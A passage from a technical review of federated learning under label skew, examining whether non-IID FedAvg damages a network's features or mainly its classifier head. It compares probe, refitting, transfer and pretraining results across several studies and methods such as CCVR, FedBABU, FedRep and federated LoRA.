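The circuit results are the weakest evidence for that conclusion. The sufficiency score counts only images of the target class, so a circuit that labels every image a cat would score 100% for cats. A probe using the whole representation reached only 64.7% over all classes, so about 40 channels are unlikely to recognise every cat and also reject everything else. The optimisation probably selected channels that favour the cat output regardless of the image. Even if a circuit did recognise cats, that would not show that the intact model uses it.

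The researchers also removed each circuit and measured the remaining accuracy. Accuracy on cats and deer was already 0%, so their results after removal are uninformative. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 0% on trucks and from 82.1% to 28.0% on birds. On Fashion-MNIST, removing the bag circuit lowered the CNN's accuracy on bags only from 96.5% to 81.3%, so the CNN could still recognise most bags using other channels.

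The 98.7% overlap between dictionaries is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a concept counts as common to both models if it responds noticeably in each, even if it is much less useful in one. The translation accuracy is better evidence, but the researchers trained the autoencoder on representations of the test images, which may have raised that accuracy. They also used a linear map to align the skewed CNN's representations with the IID model's, which raised the IID head's accuracy from 12.7% to 66.3%. But a linear map followed by a linear head is itself a linear classifier, so this check gives much the same information as a probe.

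The probes are stronger evidence, but the CNN's representation has 4,096 numbers, so a probe trained on 50,000 images can combine many weak features. The study also has no untrained backbone as a baseline. However, the probes can also underestimate the features. On CIFAR-10 with IID data, the ResNet's probe reached 54.0%, while the ResNet's own head reached 59.7%. Both are linear classifiers on the same representation, so the probe probably needed more training.

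Refitting on 200 images has the opposite problem, because the CNN's head has about 41,000 weights. At α = 0.05, the refitted model was 15 points below the original IID model but 12.6 points below the refitted IID model, because refitting also lowered the IID model's accuracy. In the dense controls, the gap after refitting was only 2.0 points, mainly because refitting cut the IID model's accuracy from 74.2% to 62.7%. Full probes on the dense models gave 74.2% with IID data and 65.8% at α = 0.05. This 8.4-point loss is more than twice the loss in the sparse models, so ordinary FedAvg may damage the backbone more than the main results suggest.

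The server also gave every client equal weight when averaging, whereas standard FedAvg weights clients by dataset size. If the Dirichlet split left some clients with very few images, their heads had too much influence, which could have exaggerated the misalignment.

### How much accuracy a new head restores

The idea that skew mainly damages the head is older than these experiments. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, compared the layers of ten clients' models after local training on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' outputs, with one row per image and each column shifted to have mean zero, then

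$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

The score is 1 if the arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. Similarity between clients was lower in deeper layers and lowest in the head. Luo and colleagues concluded that the head was the main reason for the loss of accuracy. But the head's output also includes the differences that built up in earlier layers, and clients with different classes would probably give different class scores anyway. Low similarity in the head therefore does not show how much of the accuracy loss the head causes.

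Their own refitting experiment answers that question more directly. FedAvg's accuracy was 68.6% at α = 0.5 and 52.3% at α = 0.05. Refitting the head on all the training images raised these accuracies to 72.5% and 57.5%, but the gap between the two levels of skew only narrowed from 16.3 to 15.0 percentage points.

Yu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *TCT*, found a more even division. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and strong label skew. FedAvg reached 56.9%, compared with 91.9% for training on the pooled data, and a probe on FedAvg's backbone reached 77.9%. A probe on an untrained backbone reached only 35.4%, so FedAvg had clearly learned useful features. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy skew cost in each experiment, first with the model's own head and then with a new or refitted head trained on the full training set:

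| Study and network | Comparison | Loss with own head | Loss with new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistic Evidence*, sparse CNN, CIFAR-10 | IID and α = 0.05 | 25.2 | 3.8 |
| *Mechanistic Evidence*, dense CNN, CIFAR-10 | IID and α = 0.05 | 24.3 | 8.4 |
| *Mechanistic Evidence*, sparse ResNet, CIFAR-10 | IID and α = 0.05 | 25.5 | 4.6 |
| *Mechanistic Evidence*, sparse CNN, Fashion-MNIST | IID and α = 0.05 | 14.2 | 1.4 |
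| Yu and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Pooled training and FedAvg | 35.0 | 14.0 |
| Luo and colleagues, CNN, CIFAR-10 | α = 0.5 and α = 0.05 | 16.3 | 15.0 |

Replacing the head removes most of the loss in the 2026 models, 60% of it in Yu and colleagues' model, and almost none in Luo and colleagues' model. The milder starting point does not explain the result for Luo and colleagues' model, because the sparse CNN lost 20.7 points with its own head between α = 0.5 and α = 0.05, but only 2.8 with a probe.

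A more likely explanation is that the two networks' backbones end at different points. In the 2026 CNN, the head directly follows the convolutional layers. Luo and colleagues' network has four fully connected layers between the convolutional layers and the head, and these may adapt to each client's classes much as the head does. The same kind of bias would then count as damage to the head in the 2026 CNN but as damage to the backbone in Luo and colleagues' network.

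Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because damage in their network was greatest near the output. They divided the network into seven parts and retrained the last few on pooled data. Retraining only the head gave 77.9% accuracy, retraining the last two parts gave 87.0%, and retraining the last three gave 89.3%. When the frozen layers had random weights instead, retraining the last two parts gave only 67.3% and retraining the last three gave 80.2%, so FedAvg's early layers were much better than random ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that early layers detect simple patterns such as edges, which are useful whatever the label, so the clients' data are effectively IID for those layers.

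### Repairing the head without pooling images

A real server cannot collect the clients' images to refit the head. Luo and colleagues therefore proposed Classifier Calibration with Virtual Representations (CCVR), which uses summary statistics instead. After federated training, each client computes the mean and covariance of its representations for each class. If client $k$ has $N_{c,k}$ images of class $c$, with mean representation $\mu_{c,k}$, the server computes the overall mean as

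$$\mu_c=\sum_k\frac{N_{c,k}}{N_c}\,\mu_{c,k},$$

where $N_c$ is the total number of images in the class. It combines the covariances in a similar way and adds the spread between the clients' means. The server then draws artificial representations from a normal distribution with this mean and covariance, and trains the head on them. This gives the head examples of all classes, although a client with only one cat would reveal that cat's exact representation.

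CCVR raised FedAvg's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 62.7% at α = 0.1, and from 52.3% to 55.0% at α = 0.05. Refitting the head on the real training images gave 64.7% and 57.5%. On CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar photographs, CCVR raised accuracy from 60.2% to 70.0%. On CIFAR-100 it gained only 0.4 points, but refitting on real images gained only 0.6, so a better head could recover little accuracy there. Luo and colleagues also tried to keep the head from becoming biased during training, by normalising its weights or holding them close to the global values. Neither method improved accuracy by more than about one point.

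Refitting can also change which training method looks best. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.05, MOON was less accurate than FedAvg, at 49.9% compared with 52.3%. After refitting on the real images, MOON reached 58.1% and FedAvg 57.5%. The accuracies with the original heads did not show that MOON's features were at least as good as FedAvg's.

Yu and colleagues also address damage in earlier layers. Their method, train-convexify-train (TCT), first trains a network with FedAvg. It then describes each image by how the network's output would respond to small changes in its weights, using a random sample of 100,000 weights from the whole network. The clients fit a linear model to these descriptions with SCAFFOLD. For a linear model with a squared loss, every local minimum is a global minimum, and SCAFFOLD corrects client drift well in this setting. TCT improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 37 points, which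 suggests that FedAvg's network held much more useful information than its output reflected.

### Similarity measures that point to the features

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *FedFN*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Luo and colleagues. Their four-factor analysis, which also appears in *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models*, compares directions by cosine similarity. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. A class's prototype is the average representation of its test images, and the four factors are:

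- weight similarity, between the head's rows for different classes;
- inter-class similarity, between the prototypes of different classes;
- intra-class similarity, between the images of a class and their prototype;
- prototype-weight alignment, between each prototype and the head's row for that class.

Kim and colleagues trained VGG11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. When they reduced the maximum number of classes per client from ten to two, inter-class and intra-class similarity both rose and alignment fell, while the rows of the head remained distinct. They concluded that skew harms the features more than the head.

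The measures do not separate lost features from a misaligned classifier so clearly. If the cat and dog rows of a head switched places, weight similarity would stay the same, but the model would label cats as dogs and dogs as cats. Alignment would detect the error. Kim and colleagues count alignment as a feature-related factor, but it depends on the head as much as on the features.

Inter-class similarity can also rise without making classes harder to separate. For example, two prototypes at (1,0) and (0,1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (3,3) to every representation moves them to (4,3) and (3,4) and raises the cosine to 0.96. The distance between the classes is unchanged, and a probe with an adjustable constant for each class would be just as accurate as before. Worse similarity scores are therefore compatible with the nearly steady probe accuracy in the 2026 experiments.

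Kim and colleagues also found that local models produce longer representation vectors for the classes they were trained on than for others. Their remedy, FedFN, divides each representation by its length before it reaches the head. This raised accuracy from 74.2% to 77.8% with two classes per client, and from 82.0% to 83.8% with up to ten. The larger gain under stronger skew fits their explanation. But a representation's length also determines how far each training step moves the head, so FedFN changes how both the head and the feature extractor learn.

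### Training without an averaged head

The backbone and the head can also damage each other. The update to the head contains the representation $z$, while the gradient that reaches the backbone is $W^{\top}(p-e_y)$, where $W$ is the head, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $e_y$ the label vector. Each client's backbone and head therefore adapt to each other. *FedFA* (Zhou, Zhang and Tsang, 2022) describes a vicious cycle in which inconsistent features make the clients' heads diverge, and the diverging heads make the features less consistent. In its experiments with ten clients, both problems appeared together, under label skew as well as feature skew. Its method gives all clients the same reference representation for each class and aligns both the features and the heads with it.

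A simpler way to break the cycle is to leave the head untrained. In FedBABU, by Oh and colleagues, the head keeps its random starting weights, and clients train and average only the backbone. The head's random rows are almost perpendicular in a space with many dimensions, so they give each class a separate target. When trained on pooled CIFAR-100 data, a network with a frozen random head was about as accurate as one with a trained head.

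Kim and colleagues compared FedAvg with and without a frozen head in several settings. The accuracies of the global models, in per cent, were:

| Network and dataset | Maximum classes per client | Trained head | Frozen head |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 73.6 | 73.1 |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82.1 | 81.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 41.5 | 49.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
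| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 37.3 | 43.2 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 43.4 | 39.6 |

Freezing the head helped ResNet-18 and MobileNet under strong skew, as the misalignment explanation predicts, but it reduced MobileNet's accuracy under mild skew and made little difference to VGG11. So training the head is not always harmful, even when each client has only two classes.

Oh and colleagues also tested the backbones without their heads. Each client computed the average representation of each of its classes and assigned each test image to the class with the closest average. On CIFAR-100, with at most ten classes per client and every client in every round, FedAvg's accuracy rose from 37.3% with its head to 67.2% without it. Most of that increase probably came from excluding the 90 or more classes the client lacked. FedBABU's backbone, tested the same way, reached 71.2%, so its features were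 somewhat better. However, its lead was almost as large when clients had most of the classes (50.0% for FedBABU and 46.2% for FedAvg), so the improvement may have little to do with skew.

Fine-tuning results also suggest that FedAvg's features may have been nearly as good as FedBABU's before fine-tuning, with a head that took longer to correct. In a harder setting, where a tenth of the clients trained in each round for ten local passes, each client then fine-tuned the whole global model on its own data. After one pass of fine-tuning, FedAvg reached 27.4% accuracy and FedBABU 63.3%. After twenty passes, they reached 64.9% and 66.3%. However, fine-tuning changed the backbone too, so FedAvg's features may have improved.

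FedRep gives each client a private head instead. Collins, Hassani and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting Shared Representations for Personalized Federated Learning*, have each client first train its head on the current backbone and then train the backbone with that head fixed. The server averages only the backbones. In a linear model with true features $B_*$ and an ideal head $w_{*,i}$ for each client, a single head $w$ minimises the average loss whenever

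$$Bw=B_*\bar w_*,$$

where $\bar w_*$ is the average of the ideal heads. This condition constrains only one direction of the backbone $B$. Private heads must satisfy $Bw_i=B_*w_{*,i}$ for every client, which determines all the features if the ideal heads vary enough. FedAvg can still learn these features, because with several local steps it does not exactly minimise the average loss.

Collins and colleagues compared the methods on clients' own test images, with 100 clients. The refitted model uses FedAvg's backbone with a head that each client tuned on its own data. Accuracies are in per cent:

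| Dataset | Classes per client | Local training only | FedAvg | FedAvg with refitted heads | FedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 89.8 | 42.7 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 70.7 | 51.8 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 75.3 | 23.9 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 41.3 | 32.0 | 55.4 | 56.1 |

With two classes per client, refitting more than doubled FedAvg's accuracy, but clients that trained alone did even better, so the increase mostly reflects the easier task. The last row is better evidence of useful features, because the refitted model was 14 points more accurate than local training. FedRep was at most 2 points better than FedAvg with refitted heads, so training with an averaged head did little lasting harm to the backbone in these settings. On handwritten letters, FedRep's lead was 6 points. But Oh and colleagues found FedRep less accurate than fine-tuned FedAvg on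 CIFAR-100, which they attribute to too little training of the backbone.

### Why fewer directions need not lower accuracy

Shi and colleagues found that skew reduces the number of directions in which representations vary substantially, but the 2026 probes lost little accuracy. Both findings can be true, because telling ten classes apart takes few directions. Adding the same number to every class score leaves the prediction unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. With $C$ classes, these differences depend on at most $C-1$ directions of the representation, or nine for CIFAR-10. A 256-dimensional representation could lose all the others without affecting the best linear classifier for those classes.

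Even two directions can be enough to separate ten classes if the images of each class lie close together. If ten class prototypes are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and each row of the head points to its own prototype, every prototype gets its highest score from the correct row. But neighbouring prototypes are only 0.62 apart, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular prototypes of the same length, so small variations between images cause more errors. Accuracy could therefore fall somewhat as directions disappear, long before the classes become impossible to separate.

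Weak directions also affect the spectrum and the probe differently. If training shrinks the representation along one direction to a hundredth of its former size, the variance there falls to a ten-thousandth, and the direction almost vanishes from the spectrum. A probe can compensate with weights a hundred times larger, provided it trains for long enough and noise does not hide the signal. The overlap between dictionaries does not rule out dimensional collapse either, because many of the 2,048 concepts can be active even if the representations occupy few directions.

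New tasks may still need the missing directions. Kim and colleagues found that features of same-class images became more alike under strong skew, which would fit such a loss.

This reconciliation is an inference, because *Mechanistic Evidence* did not measure the spectrum or test the backbones on new tasks, and Shi and colleagues' spectra come from different networks and data splits. One result also fits this explanation poorly. If a shortage of directions limited accuracy, FedDecorr should help more with 100 classes than with ten, but at α = 0.05 it helped much less on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. A direct test would measure each backbone's spectrum, then train one probe on the original classes and another on classes that no client had.

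## How well the features transfer to new tasks

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, probe accuracy on the original task fell by only 3.8 points under strong skew. New tasks are a harder test of the features because they may need directions that the original classes did not.

### Frozen and fine-tuned backbones

Researchers usually test transfer by training a new head on the frozen backbone, so the accuracy depends on features the backbone already computes. Alternatively, they fine-tune the whole network on the new data, starting from the backbone's weights. This suits tasks such as object detection, which need more than a linear head. But fine-tuning can create features the backbone lacked, so it measures how good a starting point the backbone is. With plenty of new data, even a poor backbone may look adequate. Fang and colleagues therefore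 fine-tune on only 1% or 10% of the data.

Both tests need baselines. An untrained network shows how much accuracy comes from the new data alone. Comparison with a backbone trained on IID clients shows the effect of skew, and comparison with one trained on pooled data shows the combined effect of skew and federated training.

Few federated studies both vary the skew in the training data and test the learned features on a new task. *FedRio* (2026), on detecting automated social media accounts, trains on one dataset and tests the global model on another, but only at α = 0.5. *Beyond Non-IID* (Xie, Su and Mi, 2026) treats clients as sources of knowledge for a separate target, but the target and clients draw on the same ten CIFAR-10 classes, and all the Dirichlet splits use α = 0.1. *Rethinking the Starting Point* (Chu, Han and colleagues, 2025) pretrains models across clients for later federated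 tasks, including tasks with new labels. Its 2024 preprint reports separate results for IID and non-IID downstream tasks, which shows the effect of skew after pretraining, not during it.

*Accurate and Private Diagnosis of Rare Genetic Syndromes from Facial Images* (2025) trained a face-analysis network with four clients at α = 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, then measured distances between representations of patients, including patients with rare syndromes from a separate collection. The representations were similar at all four settings. However, the study did not test the low values of α at which accuracy falls most steeply, and the clients averaged their models after every pass over the data, which limits drift.

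### Features learned without labels

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made the most extensive comparison in *Does Learning from Decentralized Non-IID Unlabeled Data Benefit from Self Supervision?*. They trained backbones with FedAvg on the same images, using either the usual classification loss or a self-supervised loss, which uses no labels.

Their default self-supervised method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping it and changing its colours. The network must give the two copies similar representations and keep other images apart. If $s$ is the cosine similarity, $z$ and $z^+$ are the representations of the two copies, and the $z_j^-$ are those of other images, the loss is

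$$-\log\frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/t}}{e^{s(z,z^+)/t}+\sum_j e^{s(z,z_j^-)/t}},$$

where the constant $t$ was 0.5. With a single other image, similarities of 0.9 to the copy and 0.1 to the other image give a loss of 0.18. If the other image is also at 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69. A client with only cats can still reduce this loss by learning to tell one cat from another, whereas a classifier on that client has nothing to distinguish.

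The first experiments divided CIFAR-10 among five clients, with splits ranging from nearly even to about two classes per client. Each client made 50 passes over its 10,000 images between rounds of model averaging, or about 2,000 training steps with batches of 256. A new linear head on the self-supervised backbone was almost as accurate under the strongest skew as with even data, while ordinary supervised FedAvg became considerably less accurate. Replacing the supervised model's head helped, but its features were still more sensitive to skew than the self-supervised ones. The self-supervised result also held when each client had a single class, and with other self-supervised methods, including one that trains a small vision transformer to fill in hidden parts of an image.

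Wang and colleagues also tested input skew. They grouped the images into five clusters using features from a network trained to classify CIFAR-10, so the clusters probably follow the labels. In the most extreme split, each client received images from only one cluster. In a cleaner test of input skew, they rotated each client's images by a different angle or redrew them in a different style. Self-supervised training was stable in all these cases.

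These experiments train and test on the same dataset, so they do not measure transfer. Two further experiments do, by probing frozen backbones on a second dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the new head could use all of the new training data or only 1% of it:

| Backbone | CIFAR-10 to STL-10, all data | CIFAR-10 to STL-10, 1% | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, all data | CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 1% |
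|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25 | 13 | 31 | 25 |
| Supervised, IID | 65 | 47 | 65 | 47 |
| Supervised, non-IID | 31 | 25 | 43 | 32 |
| Self-supervised, IID | 65 | 48 | 71 | 57 |
| Self-supervised, non-IID | 60 | 36 | 70 | 57 |

With all the data, skew lowered the supervised features' scores by 34 points on STL-10 and 22 on CIFAR-10, compared with 5 and 1 for the self-supervised features. The CIFAR-100 experiment is the better test of a new task, since STL-10's photographs fall into nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10's.

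Wang and colleagues do not state how strong the skew was in either experiment. The row for supervised IID training is identical for both pairs of datasets, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. The advantage of self-supervision on STL-10 also disappeared when clients communicated less often. The self-supervised backbone's accuracy fell to 33% with all the data and 17% with 1% of it, compared with 25% for the supervised backbone with 1%. This conflicts with the CIFAR-10 experiments, where long local training did little harm.

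The supervised models' drop of 34 points on STL-10 is also surprisingly large. The probes in *Mechanistic Evidence* lost at most 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 between the IID split and α = 0.05, and STL-10 has nearly the same classes, so a lack of features for new classes cannot easily explain the drop. The handling of batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations using statistics of the data, may have contributed. Wang and colleagues left these layers out of the averaging, so they stayed fitted to individual clients. This could harm supervised models more, because their weights moved much further apart. At α = 0.1, the distance between the global model and one client's model was 179 after supervised training and 17 after self-supervised training.

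### Detecting objects and segmenting packages

The next experiment moved from classification to detection. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet, with five clients, α = 0.2 and one local pass per round. They then fine-tuned it on pooled images from COCO, a standard dataset for finding and outlining objects. The scores are average precision, out of 100, for the boxes around objects and for their exact outlines:

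| Starting weights | Boxes | Outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.5 | 19.4 |
| Supervised, pooled data | 21.2 | 20.1 |
| Supervised, federated | 19.8 | 19.7 |
| Self-supervised, pooled data | 23.2 | 22.1 |
| Self-supervised, federated | 22.1 | 20.7 |

Federated self-supervised weights were a better starting point than federated supervised weights, by 2.3 points for boxes and 1.0 for outlines. For boxes, the federated supervised weights did worse than random ones. Moving from pooled to federated training lowered scores by 1.1 points for boxes and 1.4 for outlines with self-supervised weights, and by 1.4 and 0.4 with supervised weights. These results do not show that self-supervision is more robust to federated training, and much of the self-supervised weights' advantage was already there with pooled data.

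The skew was also mild, because with only five clients, each typically still had about 33 effective classes out of 100. Wang and colleagues did not include IID clients in this comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of skew from that of federated training.

The last dataset came from an Amazon warehouse, where a robot picks packages from a conveyor belt. The packages differ from one recording session to another, and each client had the images from one session. After self-supervised training, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the network to outline packages, using all, 10% or 1% of the labelled images:

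| Starting weights | All labels | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.8 | 59.2 | 47.0 |
| Self-supervised, pooled data | 61.6 | 60.4 | 49.5 |
| Self-supervised, federated | 61.2 | 60.1 | 48.8 |

Federated training kept between half and three quarters of the benefit of pooled pretraining. When all the labels were used, that benefit was under one point. The experiment had no supervised backbone for comparison, and its labels came from Amazon's software, which makes some mistakes. The experiment does show that the method works on data with naturally occurring differences.

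### Why ignoring labels may keep more features

Wang and colleagues explain the results with a linear model in which $K$ clients share $2K$ classes. Client $k$ holds mostly two classes, which lie on opposite sides of zero along one axis, $e_k$. Its images vary more strongly along the other clients' axes, but that variation is unrelated to the images' labels.

The backbone is a matrix $w$, and adding independent random noise $\xi$ and $\xi'$ to an image $x$ makes the two altered copies. The simplified self-supervised loss is

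$$\mathcal L_k(w)=-\mathbb E\big[(w(x+\xi))^{\top}w(x+\xi')\big]+\tfrac12\|w^{\top}w\|_F^2.$$

The noise averages out. If $X_k=\mathbb E[xx^{\top}]$ records how strongly the client's images extend in each direction, the loss is equal, apart from a constant, to

$$\tfrac12\|X_k-w^{\top}w\|_F^2.$$

The best backbone therefore reproduces $X_k$ as closely as its number of features allows by keeping the directions along which the images extend furthest, regardless of the images' labels.

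In a simple example, two clients hold images with two values each. Client 1's classes lie at +1 and −1 on the horizontal axis, and images of both classes have a vertical value of 0 or −3 with equal probability. $X_1$ then has 1 and 4.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A self-supervised backbone with two features keeps both directions. A classifier with the smallest possible weights uses only the horizontal direction, because the vertical value is unrelated to the label. If client 2's classes differ vertically instead, client 1's supervised backbone has discarded the feature client 2 needs.

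The theorem measures how much of each axis lies within the space of learned features, from 0 for none to 1 for all. For a self-supervised client, this value is within about $d^{-4/5}$ of 1 on every other client's axis, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. The same holds for the global self-supervised model on all $K$ axes. Supervised clients learn their own axis, and their features have a correlation of at most about $d^{-1/10}$ with the others. The self-supervised features are therefore more uniform, meaning that clients with different classes learn nearly the same ones.

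The proof covers linear networks and compares the weights that minimise each loss, not those FedAvg reaches after a certain number of rounds. For supervised learning it covers only the clients' own models, so it does not show that a global supervised model loses features. In the example, one supervised client keeps the horizontal direction and the other keeps the vertical one, so their average might well have both, much as Collins and colleagues proved for a different linear model.

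The theorem also relies on data constructed so that every client's images vary strongly along the axes needed to recognise the other clients' classes. Photographs of cats and dogs contain edges, textures and backgrounds that help to recognise trucks, but if none of them contains a wheel, the network cannot learn about wheels from them, whatever loss is used. The number of clients in the theorem also grows only as $d^{1/20}$, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. Ignoring constant factors, ten clients would need images with $10^{20}$ values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, for which $d^{-1/10}$ is 0.45, so the limit on supervised features is weak at realistic sizes.

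Even when each client learns uniform features, averaging the clients' models may not produce a good model, because two networks can represent the same image in different ways. Wang and colleagues' method, FeatARC, adds a loss that keeps each client's representations close to the global model's, and sorts clients into two groups, each with its own model. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data it reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 80.5% for an earlier method, FedU. Part of that gain may come from having two models, because each client's data were tested with its group's model.

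### Starting from pretrained weights

A model can also learn general features before federated training begins. Early federated experiments nearly always started from random weights, although many real servers could use a model pretrained on public data. Two studies from 2022 showed how much the starting weights matter.

*Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 optimisation methods on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and two collections of online posts. The gap between IID and non-IID training was much smaller when training started from pretrained weights. Clients could also train longer between averaging rounds without reducing the final accuracy, and methods designed to counter heterogeneity lost most of their advantage over simpler ones.

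Chen, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance and Applicability of Pre-Training for Federated Learning*, measured the gap between federated and pooled training on several image datasets. They used CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet with ten clients at α = 0.3, photographs of species from iNaturalist divided by location among 136 clients, and street scenes from Cityscapes divided among 18 cities. They pretrained on real photographs or on fractals, abstract shapes that a program draws by repeating a few random transformations. The table gives the federated model's score, with its shortfall against pooled training from the same start in brackets. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except on Cityscapes, where they measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones:

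| Dataset | Random start | Pretrained on fractals | Pretrained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.7 (9.0) | 84.9 (7.1) | 90.8 (2.5) |
| TinyImageNet | 42.4 (5.1) | 45.7 (3.4) | 50.3 (2.6) |
| iNaturalist | 12.2 (36.3) | 17.7 (32.5) | 45.6 (12.8) |
| Cityscapes | 41.0 (16.2) | 64.9 (2.3) | 67.6 (3.5) |

Pretraining on photographs removed about half of the shortfall on TinyImageNet and between 65% and 78% of it on the other datasets. On CIFAR-10, some of this reduction may be a ceiling effect, because pooled training had little room to improve beyond 91.7%. A ceiling effect cannot explain the iNaturalist result, where the best pooled model reached only 58.4%.

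The shortfall reflects all the disadvantages of federated training, not only skew. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues isolated the skew in experiments on CIFAR-10, where pretraining narrowed the gap between α = 0.1 and α = 10 from 12.0 points to 2.4. *FedYolo* (2023) found that larger pretrained transformers were more robust to skew on CIFAR-100.

Nguyen et al. and Chen et al. give different accounts of what changes during training. In Nguyen et al.'s experiments, client updates were almost perpendicular to one another when training started from random weights, and more alike when it started from pretrained ones. Averaging perpendicular updates produces a much shorter update. If ten have equal length, their average is only 32% as long as each one. The loss surface was also less sharply curved at the start with pretrained weights. Its largest curvature on CIFAR-10 was 662 with pretrained weights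 and 4,843 with random ones, though the difference was much smaller on the Stack Overflow posts (151 and 185).

Chen and colleagues found that client models still drifted when training started from a pretrained model. With or without pretraining, local training left the clients' models noticeably less accurate on the overall test set than the global model they had started from. But pretraining improved the result of averaging them. When the researchers searched for the mixture of client models with the highest test accuracy, FedAvg's simple average came much closer to it with pretraining than without.

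The two findings are compatible because clients' updates can point in similar directions across most of the network while each client gets worse at the classes it lacks. If that damage is mostly in the heads, whose biases differ between clients, averaging the models can partly cancel it.

### Adapters and prompts for foundation models

Foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data, are usually too big for clients to retrain in full, so clients often train low-rank (LoRA) adapters instead. Each adapter adds a correction $BA$ of rank $r$ to a pretrained weight matrix. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* finds that as α falls, several federated LoRA methods lose accuracy sharply and fall further behind full fine-tuning, even when all clients use the same rank.

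The paper attributes this partly to clients choosing different directions. If client $i$ learns the correction $B_iA_i$, the average correction for $M$ clients is

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}B_iA_i,$$

which can have rank up to $Mr$. With ten clients and rank 8, the average can have rank 80. If all clients choose the same eight directions, it still has rank 8. Skewed clients have less reason to agree, so their average contains more directions that no single client could have used.

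Averaging the two factors separately keeps the rank at $r$ but changes the result. For two clients it gives

$$\tfrac14(B_1A_1+B_1A_2+B_2A_1+B_2A_2),$$

and the two middle terms combine one client's input directions with the other's output directions, which neither client trained. A third option is to fix $A$ for everyone and train only $B$. The average then has rank $r$ and no mixed terms. This makes training more stable under severe skew, but it reduces accuracy on IID data because the adapters can express less.

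*Rethinking LoRA* argues that averaging clients' low-rank updates can produce a higher-rank update that leaves the region where training is stable. Small disagreements between clients easily raise the rank, because low-rank updates are a tiny part of all possible ones. For a 768 × 768 matrix, rank-8 updates have 12,224 degrees of freedom out of 589,824, or about 2%. But high rank cannot be harmful in itself, because full fine-tuning has no rank limit and handles skewed data better. A more plausible problem is that each client tunes a few directions with all others fixed, and the average then changes many more.

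A second mismatch involves the optimiser. AdamW, the usual choice for LoRA, adjusts the step for each weight using a running record of past gradients. Clients with different data build up different records, and most federated LoRA methods do not reconcile them. The paper shows cases in which the clients' training loss keeps falling while the global model stops improving or gets worse. In its method, FedGaLore, each client's low-rank directions follow that client's gradients, and the server combines the part of the optimiser records that clients have in common. FedGaLore's performance stays close to that of full fine-tuning as skew increases. These comparisons use the tasks the clients trained on, so they do not show whether the adapters also damage features that other tasks need.

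Prompt learning changes even less of the model. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classifies an image by comparing its representation with those of the class names. Clients can keep CLIP's image and text networks fixed and train only the prompt, a few vectors added to each class name. The server then averages the clients' prompts.

Pan, Huang and Shi (2024), in *Federated Learning from Vision-Language Foundation Models*, apply the feature-learning theory of Huang and colleagues to federated prompt learning. They write the prompt as a weighted sum of features, some useful to all clients, some to only a few and some irrelevant. A useful feature's weight grows in proportion to the number of clients that need it. With ten clients and equally strong features, a feature that all ten need gains ten times as much weight as one that a single client needs. To protect the local features,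 Pan and colleagues combine the averaged prompt with a private one for each client.

Pan and colleagues assume that the pretrained networks already contain all the features, so in this theory skew affects only how strongly the prompt uses each one.

### Does pretraining preserve features or supply them?

Pretraining could help by protecting the network from damage during local training and averaging, so that it learns and keeps features it would otherwise lose. It could also help by providing features that the clients could not have learned from their own data.

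Fractals help separate these explanations because they contain no animals, cars or roads and can supply only general features, such as responses to edges and shapes. On Cityscapes, fractals raised the score by 23.9 points and photographs by 26.6, so most of the benefit there did not depend on having seen real objects. On CIFAR-10, however, fractals raised it by 2.2 points and photographs by 8.1, and on iNaturalist the gains were 5.5 and 33.4. Features of real objects seem to account for most of the benefit on those two datasets.

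Chen and colleagues also pretrained without any outside data. Clients first trained a shared backbone on their own images with a self-supervised loss, then trained it with labels as usual. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, this raised accuracy from 74.4% to 79.8%. Extra rounds of ordinary FedAvg did not have the same effect, so the clients' images must have contained useful information that supervised federated training had not captured. When the network started from ImageNet weights, the self-supervised stage added only 0.1 points, probably because those weights already provided most of the same benefit.

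Zhu and colleagues give more direct evidence that pretraining protects features. They compared a ResNet-50's features before and after averaging, and found that averaging disturbed them less when the network started from ImageNet weights. They suggest that the early layers already work well after pretraining, so less damage builds up from layer to layer.

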